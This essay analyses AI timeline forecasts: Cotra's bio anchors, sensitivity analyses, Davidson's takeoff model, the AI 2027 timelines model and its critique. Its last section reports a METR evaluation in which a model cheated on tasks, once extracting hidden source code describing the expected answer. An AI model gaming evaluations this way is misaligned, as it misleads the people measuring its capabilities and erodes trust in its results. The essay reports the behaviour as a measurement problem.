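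The cost of chip factories might impose a later limit. Another commenter on the critique of Cotra's supply assumptions notes that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every 4 years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year, so the trend has to break well before then. Someone replied that factories had also become more productive, which kept the cost of each chip fairly steady. The commenter answered that a company can't build a fiftieth of a factory, and that smaller factories are much less efficient.

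Epoch AI's *Projecting Compute Trends* treats the date of the slowdown as uncertain. It simulates 10,000 paths in which training compute grows at the fast rate of the deep learning era, then returns to the slower rate that preceded it, at a date that varies from path to path. This seems better than a fixed limit, because a forecaster who is unsure whether growth will slow in 2030 or 2060 can include both possibilities. In those simulations, the projected training run for 2025 was about 8e25 FLOP, below the median requirement of every one of Cotra's anchors.

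### The Moore's law objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the conclusion of Cotra's model follows from its assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely, with the biology adding very little. Moore's law strictly refers to the number of transistors on a chip, but in these forecasts it means the steady fall in the price of computation. As Alexander summarises the objection in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, if the law holds for long enough, developers will eventually have enough computation for anything, even a simulation of 500 million years of evolution.

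Karnofsky concluded from Ajeya Cotra's report that computation would probably be plentiful by the end of the century, even by quite conservative estimates of what transformative AI needs. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that this conclusion results mainly from assuming that the price of computation will halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, when it had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade.

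Alexander replied that Cotra's forecast has many background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. He thought that, given those assumptions, the model is still useful for calculating when transformative AI will arrive.

The date doesn't follow from Moore's law alone. In the example with constant growth, requirements of 1e28 and 1e41 FLOP give dates 33 years apart under the same hardware trend. Hardware also provides only part of the growth. In the example with limits, which reaches 1e35 FLOP in 2053, spending contributes 5 orders of magnitude by then, cheaper hardware 4 and better algorithms 3. Cotra also didn't assume that Moore's law would hold indefinitely, since she stopped the fall in hardware prices after 6 orders of magnitude.

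Comparing a hardware slowdown to a meteor strike is less convincing, because a meteor strike is so unlikely that a forecaster can ignore it without much loss, whereas hardware progress was already slowing when Cotra wrote. Her halving time of 2.5 years was a compromise between the older, faster trend and the recent, slower one. Hadshar quotes her as considering the hardware forecast most solid until about 2040, more than a decade before her median date.

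If hardware prices had stayed at their 2020 level, effective compute in the example with limits would reach only about 2e32 FLOP by 2100, which is less than the median requirement. The chance of transformative AI arriving this century would fall from 87% to 19%. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century than against the claim that different requirements imply different dates.

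By 2026, Alexander thought the assumption had turned out not to matter very much, because AI developers were on track to build human-level AI before Moore's law broke down. That defence depends on the compute requirement being fairly low. To reach the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP by 2100, even with all the algorithmic progress and spending that Cotra allowed, hardware would have to contribute about 6.7 OOM, which is more than she thought possible.

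## Finding the input that decides the date

The example forecast fixes the growth of effective compute at 0.39 OOM a year, so only the requirement is uncertain. Sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when the inputs change, shows that treating only the requirement as uncertain is unreasonable here. Modest uncertainty about the growth rate affects the date more than uncertainty about the requirement does, even though the requirement could be wrong by many powers of ten.

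### Changing one input at a time

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis moves one input across its plausible range and keeps the others at their central values. Suppose the forecaster thinks the growth rate could be off by a factor of 2 either way, and the effective compute available in 2020 by a factor of 10 either way. If both ranges are 90% intervals, the results are:

| Input | 90% interval | Earliest date | Latest date | Difference (years) |
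|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in 2020 | 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | 2048 | 2053 | 5 |
| Requirement | 1e30 to 9e39 FLOP | 2038 | 2063 | 25 |
| Growth rate | 0.20 to 0.78 OOM a year | 2035 | 2081 | 46 |

The requirement's interval spans a factor of several billion, while the growth rate's spans only a factor of four. The growth rate still moves the date almost twice as far, because an error in it accumulates every year until the requirement is met.

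The wait t is the gap G divided by the growth rate g, so for small errors

Δt/t ≈ ΔG/G − Δg/g

where Δ means the error in each quantity. An error of one standard deviation in the requirement is 3 OOM out of a gap of 12, which changes the wait by about 25%. A 25% error in the growth rate does the same. That is the difference between effective compute growing 2.5 times a year and 3.1 times a year, and it would be bold to claim more accuracy than that over three decades. A 90% interval of a factor of 2 either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 42%, well over the threshold.

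The threshold depends on the forecast. If the requirement had a standard deviation of 5 OOM, the threshold would also be about 42%, and the two inputs would matter equally. A smaller gap raises the threshold too, because an error in the growth rate has fewer years to build up.

Growth in effective compute is the sum of three rates, for hardware, algorithms and spending, so an error in any one of them has a smaller proportional effect on the total. If each rate could be off by a factor of 2 and the errors were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 24%, almost exactly at the threshold. But the errors probably aren't independent. A boom in AI attracts money for both data centres and researchers, so spending growth and algorithmic progress could both be faster than expected.

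### Splitting the variance

Changing one input at a time misses what happens when several are wrong together. A more complete method is to draw every input at random in a Monte Carlo simulation and calculate how much of the variance in the date comes from each one. Statisticians call these shares Sobol indices.

To find the index for the growth rate, the forecaster fixes the rate at one value, lets the requirement vary, and calculates the average date, then repeats this for many growth rates. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the dates. It is near 0 if the averages are nearly the same, which means the growth rate hardly matters, and near 1 if they vary almost as much as the individual dates, which means the growth rate explains nearly all the variation.

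If the growth rate is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, its index in the example is 72% and the requirement's index is 23%. The remaining 5% comes from the interaction between them, because a high requirement causes a much longer delay when growth is slow.

| Uncertain inputs | Median date | 90% interval | Chance before 2030 | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement only | 2051 | 2038 to 2063 | 0.4% | 8% |
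| Growth rate only | 2051 | 2035 to 2081 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Both | 2050 | 2033 to 2087 | 2% | 21% |

The median again barely moves, but arrival before 2030 is about five times as likely with both uncertainties as with either alone. A fairly low requirement and fairly fast growth can together produce an early date even when neither is extreme enough to do so alone. A forecaster worried about early arrival should look at these probabilities as well as the Sobol indices, because much of the variance comes from very late dates.

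### Cotra's evidence on algorithmic progress

Cotra gave the requirement a wide distribution but used single values for the rates at which algorithms improved and hardware prices fell. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her warning that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. They took six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also cited progress in software for solving scheduling and planning problems, where the time required on fixed hardware had halved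 about every 13 months for 21 years. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, which covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. She didn't examine it in detail, but Christiano told her that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet measure how much computation a transformative model needs. Improvements would therefore have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

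The adjustment delays the example's median date by about seven years. With a halving time of 16 months for algorithms, the example gives 2044 instead of 2051. Even the least cautious reading of her evidence, which uses the fastest rate, a halving every 13 months, gives 2042.

Soon after Cotra released the draft, a reader suggested that several independent processes might each limit algorithmic progress, which would call for a broad distribution. Cotra agreed that the uncertainty, which the published dates didn't include, should be "pretty wide", and listed it among the most important subjects for further research, along with model size and effective horizon length.

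Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the same criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for the halving time of hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms, instead of distributions that changed over time. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also expected algorithms to improve faster than she did. Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements before seeing which way they would move the date, and would have published them even if they had made it later. In December 2023 he added that even his most aggressive forecast had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

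Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with such distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. That depends on how wide the distribution would have been, because sensitivity analysis ranks inputs by the uncertainty the forecaster assigns them and can't correct a range that is too narrow. If Cotra had used 13 to 36 months as a 90% interval in the example, and left hardware and spending fixed, algorithms would have accounted for less than a fifth of the variance, and the analysis would have identified the requirement as the crucial input instead. For algorithms to matter as much as the requirement, the interval around her 2.5 years would have had to run from about 7.5 months to 10 years, and neither of her studies contained a rate as fast as 7.5 months.

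### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

A different check is to run the same model with someone else's inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions). Nobody in the tournament forecast the training requirement, but some questions were close enough to Cotra's other inputs for Hadshar to substitute the superforecasters' answers.

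| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (by 2025) | $35 million (by 2024) |
| Doubling time of spending on that run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

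These answers moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. The optimistic and pessimistic ends of the superforecasters' ranges gave dates of about 2065 and after 2100. The probability of having enough compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending was the largest cause, followed by the slower fall in hardware prices.

The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but this did little to offset the other changes. One reason is that Cotra limits how far algorithms can improve. If the limit is 3 OOM, algorithms reach it in 16 years at a halving time of 1.6 years. After that, hardware and spending together add only 0.11 OOM a year at the superforecasters' rates, so each further OOM takes about nine years. The tournament question was about image classification, so Hadshar also tried a slower rate of algorithmic improvement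 to allow for the difference between that and transformative AI. This barely changed the results, as one would expect if algorithms get most of the way to the limit at either rate.

Some of the tournament's inputs soon proved wrong. By 2023, according to Hadshar, the most expensive known training run had already cost more than the $35 million forecast for 2024, and actual FLOP per dollar was above the superforecasters' 90% interval. Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar was closer but also too low. Her forecast of a $1 billion training run still looked too high, and she had become less confident of it in 2022. These errors are a good reason to doubt the 2090 date, which depends most on spending growing slowly from a very low starting point.

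The superforecasters wouldn't have endorsed that date. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. The survey's definition required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, which may explain part of the gap, but they probably also rejected some of the model's assumptions.

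A reader of the comparison argued that it left out the most important input, the compute requirement. He said that replacing Cotra's requirement distribution with one he found reasonable, while keeping her other inputs, moved the median earlier, to about 2030. The requirement can matter this much even if the growth rate supplies most of the variance in one person's forecast, because two people's estimates of the requirement can differ by much more than the uncertainty either of them states. The inputs also aren't fully independent, since anyone who thought transformative AI needed only a little more compute would expect companies to spend more to get it.

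### The 2025 recalculation

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements of recent growth, which neither Davidson nor Cotra had. Davidson's model, from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, extends Cotra's by letting partly capable AI speed up research. The table below compares Epoch AI's measurements with the long-run assumptions behind the example, as yearly multiples.

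| Source of growth | Cotra's long-run assumptions | Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | About 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical compute (spending × FLOP per dollar) | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | About 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | About 12 |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this work to explain why Cotra's date was too late, though its totals differ slightly. Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, with physical compute growing 3.6 times and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient. He also writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected total growth of 3.6 times a year. This looks like a mistake, because Crox puts the total in Davidson's original model at about 2.5, Cotra's long-run assumptions also multiply to about 2.5, and 3.6 is Alexander's own figure for measured growth in physical compute alone.

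Correcting the growth rate to 10.7 times a year, or 1.03 OOM, moves the example's median date from 2051 to 2032. This one change puts the median outside the original 90% interval of 2038 to 2063, even though that interval allowed for nearly ten OOM of uncertainty about the requirement. Allowing for a factor-of-2 error in the growth rate would have helped only slightly, because the resulting distribution gives about a 1% chance of growth this fast.

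Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% Cotra assumed. He says that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. In the example with constant growth, the correction moves the median to 2036, which supports him. But in the version with limits, where algorithms can improve by only 3 OOM, threefold yearly progress reaches the limit by 2026 instead of 2045. The median stays at 2053, because by then algorithms have contributed the same 3 OOM at either rate. To get an earlier median, Cotra would have had to raise the limit as well as the rate.

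Most of the change in date also comes from growth after 2025. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $1 billion by 2025, a fiftyfold increase (1.7 OOM). Hardware and algorithms add about 1.2 OOM, so her near-term assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by about 2.9 OOM over those five years. At 10.7 times a year, it would grow by 5.1 OOM. The difference of about 2.2 OOM equals a little under six years of growth at 0.39 OOM a year, less than a third of the change from 2051 to 2032. The 2032 date requires the fast growth to continue until then. If growth in the example fell back to 0.39 OOM a year in 2028, the median would be 2038.

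Alexander says that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gave a date of 2030. Crox also made a second change, which had a larger effect. He lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, after judging that late-2024 AI systems could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Davidson's central estimates add another factor of 100 between 1% and 20%. Crox put the 2024 systems at about 1e27 FLOP and counted up from there.

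| Change | Full automation in Davidson's model | Median date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2051 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 | 2032 |
| Requirement lower by 3.7 OOM only | 2032 | 2041 |
| Both | Late 2028 | 2028 |

The example's column uses growth of 10.7 times a year. In Davidson's model, the lower requirement brings the date forward by eight years and faster growth by about five. In the example, faster growth has the larger effect, partly because the example starts with a longer wait and has no feedback from AI to research. In both, the two changes together save fewer years than the sum of their separate savings, because a reduction of 3.7 OOM saves fewer years when supply is growing quickly. Crox considered several scenarios, with dates from 2026 in the most aggressive to about 2035 or 2036 in the most conservative, and summarised his results as around 2030.

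The 2.5% figure is a judgement supported by some evidence. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that leading systems in late 2024 scored about as well on a set of research engineering problems as human researchers given around four hours. Crox admitted that such results were hard to convert into a percentage of all research tasks, and considered 1% and 10% as alternatives. In his conservative scenario he used 1% and widened the distance between 1% and full automation from 6 OOM to 8, which raised the requirement to 1e35 FLOP. Epoch AI's growth figures are a fairly direct correction to Cotra's assumptions, but the lower requirement replaces one uncertain estimate with another.

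### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They acknowledged that they had few data points, combined results from different tests, and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a central estimate of 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60 times a year.

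If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and the example's other inputs stay the same, these estimates give very different dates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Median date in the example |
|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 2042 |
| 1.3 (Cotra's long-run assumption) | 2038 |
| 3 | 2032 |
| 6 | 2029 |
| 16 | 2027 |
| 50 | 2025 |

The forecast in the last row has already failed, because nothing like a second Industrial Revolution arrived in 2025. Someone who believes algorithms improve 50-fold a year must therefore either raise the requirement well above 1e35 FLOP or accept that many of the gains don't apply to transformative AI. A faster rate and a higher requirement move the date in opposite directions, so a forecaster who raises or lowers them together will get a narrower range of dates than one who draws them independently.

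The disagreement arises partly because researchers measure progress on different tasks. Alexander says that later research found the apparent speed of progress can vary by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where developers have already made most of the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching the image classifier of 2012 was an easy task by 2019. The gain from some improvements also depends on the size of the model. The transformer, the design behind current language models, outperforms older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale. Other improvements work for one family of models, and researchers have to rediscover them for the next.

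Selection bias can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress based on published models. Researchers make these estimates by looking for improvements over time that extra compute doesn't explain. If the developers with the most compute in a given year also have the best algorithms, researchers will attribute some of the algorithmic gains to compute and underestimate progress. If developers with less compute have better algorithms, perhaps because they need them more, researchers will overestimate progress. In a simple simulation published as a research note in August 2025, the error could reach a factor of 4 in either direction.

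The note also applied some experimental results to Epoch AI's estimate and found weak evidence that it might be 9 times too high. The factor presumably applies to the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, because dividing the yearly multiple of 3 by 9 would mean that algorithms are getting worse. In that case, algorithms would contribute only 0.05 OOM a year, and the example's median date would move from 2032 to 2040. The note called this application speculative. The evidence is too weak to replace the estimate of 3, but it is a reason to keep slow progress within the range.

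The requirement has become more important again because the gap has shrunk. If effective compute in the example had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since 2020, it would have reached about 1e30 FLOP by October 2026, 5 OOM short of the median requirement. With a standard deviation of 3 OOM in the requirement, the growth rate now matters more only if its relative uncertainty exceeds 60%, up from 25%. An uncertainty of a factor of 2 either way in future growth is below that threshold, and the requirement accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the remaining wait.

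## Forecasts in which progress speeds up

The requirement mattered again in the last calculation partly because effective compute grew at a constant rate. Many forecasters expect growth to speed up, mainly because they expect AI to do more of the research that improves AI. If it does speed up, each order of magnitude takes less time than the one before, and a huge error in the requirement may change the date by only a few months.

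### Why the dates bunch together

Suppose a quantity has to double n times to reach a requirement. The first doubling takes T months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time is less than 10T for every n, because 0.9ⁿ is always above zero. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the quantity passes any finite requirement within 45 months.

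| Doublings needed | Total increase | Months at a steady 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 23 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 90 | 40 |
| 40 | 1 trillion times | 180 | 44 |
| 80 | 1e24 times | 360 | Just under 45 |

Going from 10 doublings to 40 raises the requirement by about 9 orders of magnitude. The extra doublings add more than 11 years at a steady rate, but only 15 months, or 3.3 times the length of the first doubling, on the accelerating curve.

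Even a much gentler acceleration has a large effect on the example forecast. If the first OOM takes 2.6 years, as before, and each later OOM takes 10% less time than the one before it, the 90% interval for the date shrinks from 2038–2063 to 2033–2041. The date for the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP moves from 2066 to 2042, and no compute requirement, however large, gives a date after 2046.

Errors in the other inputs don't shrink. The total time is proportional to T, the length of the first doubling, so if that doubling takes twice as long, so does the whole wait. The limit on the total time also depends on how quickly the doublings get shorter. It is 10T if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 20T if each takes 5% less, and 5T if each takes 20% less. A forecaster who uses this curve doesn't need to know the requirement very well, but does need to know T and the rate at which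 the doublings shorten, both of which are hard to measure.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model includes a cause for the acceleration. It divides cognitive work into tasks, each with its own training requirement. AI takes over a task once developers can afford a large enough training run. Some of these tasks are part of research on algorithms and chips, so automating them speeds up that research, although the tasks that still need people slow it and improvements get harder to find. The improvements increase effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, three years later than the 2040 date that Crox's recalculation started from.

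Most of the speed-up comes late. The 4 OOM between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them would take about ten years at the example's steady rate. If AI tripled the average growth rate over that stretch, the same 4 OOM would take about three and a half years.

But a higher requirement in this model also postpones the speed-up, because the 20% point moves up along with the 100% point. Until the speed-up, progress continues at the ordinary rate. When Crox lowered the requirement by 3.7 OOM and changed nothing else, the date moved by eight years, or 2.2 years per OOM. That is not much less than the 2.6 years per OOM in the example with steady growth. So acceleration narrows the range of dates much less when it begins at a fixed distance from the requirement than when it begins today.

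### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. In a supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would develop a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and efficiently enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

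Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The table gives Lifland's inputs.

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None (a single value) |
| Time horizon required | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
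| Reduction in each later doubling time, if growth accelerates | 10% | None (a single value) |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

Lifland gave a 45% probability to accelerating growth, 45% to steady growth and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The range for the required horizon is more than 4 orders of magnitude wide, and it translates into a very different range of dates under each curve. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and counts 2,000 working hours in a year, as Lifland and Jurkovic did.

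| Curve | Months to reach 1 month | Months to reach 10 years | Months to reach 1,200 years | Width of the range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 28 | 37 | 41 | 13 |
| Steady | 42 | 73 | 104 | 62 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 65 | 168 | 365 | 300 |

Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, one eightieth of Lifland's figure, yet both got a median of 2027 from this method. On the accelerating curve, an 80-fold difference in the required horizon moves the predicted date by less than eight months.

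The full model adds a second source of acceleration by assuming that AI speeds up research as it improves. Progress therefore speeds up in calendar time even in the runs that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast.

Their other method, which they preferred, starts when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. It then adds the time to close several remaining gaps, such as working in large codebases or without outside feedback. Lifland's median for the feedback gap was 6 months, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. These estimates are already in months, so the 10% rule can't narrow them. His 80% interval for the final date ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, compared with 2025 to 2039 for the simpler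 method, although the medians were only a year apart.

### titotal's tests

The most detailed criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal worked out the equation behind the 10% rule and found that the time horizon becomes infinite after T/0.1 months, whatever the starting horizon and the requirement. After that point, the equation gives meaningless complex numbers. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a requirement of a trillion years, the curve would reach the requirement before the end of 2029. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for choosing it.

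A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The lower start adds almost 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years, but on the accelerating curve they delay reaching a required 10-year horizon by only eight months. This probably explains why the most likely date didn't change, while the runs with a constant doubling time made the median later.

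titotal also objected that the 10% figure, one of the most influential in the model, was a single value with little justification. With a 10-year requirement and a first doubling of 4.5 months, changing it to 5% gives a wait of 51 months, and changing it to 20% gives 22. That 29-month difference is more than twice what the whole range of required horizons is worth at 10%.

Past data can't determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year.

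He then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. He endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. The two right-hand columns give the dates when each curve reaches Jurkovic's and Lifland's required horizons.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
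| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The 80-fold difference in the requirement across each row has no visible effect on the date for the fastest curve, but changes it by about four years for METR's. Within each column, the dates differ by five to nine years, excluding the last row, where the curve never reaches the requirement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected coding to be automated in the future, so the two curves that reached the lower requirement by mid-2026 were too fast.

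### Lifland's reply

Lifland and his colleagues defended the accelerating curve with two arguments. The first is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, breaking up a problem and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks draw on many separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that has the general skills for a one-year project would therefore already have most of what it needs for a two-year project.

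titotal doubted the second argument because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones, and language models learn from examples. He also thought an infinite horizon made little sense, since people could accomplish a great deal given an absurdly long time. Lifland's answer was that the horizon measures AI against people, so an AI only has to match them at every length, and tasks beyond human ability don't count.

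The argument from infinity is a fair reason to expect acceleration at some point, if AI eventually surpasses people at everything, but it is little help in determining when the acceleration begins or whether 10% is the right figure. Lifland thought substantial acceleration would begin with tasks lasting weeks to months. When he wrote down his intuitions without checking what they implied, the resulting curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He still concluded that the original model should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45%. Without accelerating growth, he wrote, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 become significantly less likely, but the chance stays above 10% if the other inputs are right.

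Lifland replied to the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The ease of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI is, so a doubling at 15 minutes should take 4.5 months whenever it happens. This fits his reasons for expecting acceleration better, but every doubling between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes would then take longer than 4.5 months. Together, those doublings would delay the date by about 160 years instead of eight months.

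The choice also matters for realistic errors. Suppose the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the date for a 10-year requirement moves by less than a month. If the doubling time at 15 minutes stays fixed instead, the date moves by five months. The first treatment suits a forecaster who has measured the current doubling time directly and doubts only the starting horizon, while the second suits one who has tied doubling times to particular horizons.

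### Corrections to the model

Some of titotal's criticisms led to changes. Running the model backwards, he found that its multiplier for AI's effect on research was about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1), but a bug made the code interpolate the whole multiplier. If the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the intended method gives 1.87 halfway through, while the code gave 3.06. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months. By comparison, going from the shortest required horizon to the longest moves the predicted date by only 13 months on the accelerating curve.

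Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. He put a distribution on the 10% figure, allowed acceleration to begin at a later horizon, and changed how AI speeds up research. His median moved from 2027 to 2029 with the time horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 with the other method. titotal thought the delayed acceleration was even harder to justify, because the data would look like steady growth until it began. Zvi writes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since its publication.

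In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues estimated that all the corrections together moved the time horizon method's forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They considered this normal for such an uncertain subject and argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but the original range for the required horizon, though wide, did not account for errors like these.

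### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model*. The model predicts when an Automated Coder, a slightly less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder, will arrive and how quickly AI will then become superintelligent. Its dates for full coding automation were about three to five years later than those of the *AI 2027* models, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Time horizons in this model grow with effective compute instead of calendar time, so they grow more slowly if growth in computing power slows. Each doubling needs a median of 8% less additional effective compute than the last, whereas each doubling in the original took 10% less time than the last.

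Early in 2026, new measurements moved the dates back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these changes:

| Estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Lifland's doubling time | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Kokotajlo's required horizon | 3 years | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
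| Lifland's median for an Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo's new date is earlier mostly because he uses a shorter doubling time. Shortening a wait of almost four years in proportion to the doubling time moves the date from late 2029 to late 2028. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the wait by six months at most, and by less if growth accelerates. A modest change in the fairly well-measured doubling time therefore affected the date more than a threefold change in the required horizon, which nobody can measure.

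The group's August 2026 update, which combined three methods, was partly a response to this problem. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about the acceleration. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift is currently 2, that it must reach 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months.

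That quantity has to rise only from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, so the shape of the curve hardly matters. The doublings take 21 months at a steady rate and 18 if each takes 10% less time than the one before. With Lifland's original time horizon inputs, the same choice between curves changed the wait from 73 months to 37.

The starting value of the uplift matters more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. With his other inputs, a current uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives a wait of 13 months. METR thought its study was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

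### A current measurement with a very wide interval

Time horizons have also become harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models, but the improvement didn't last. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

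| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

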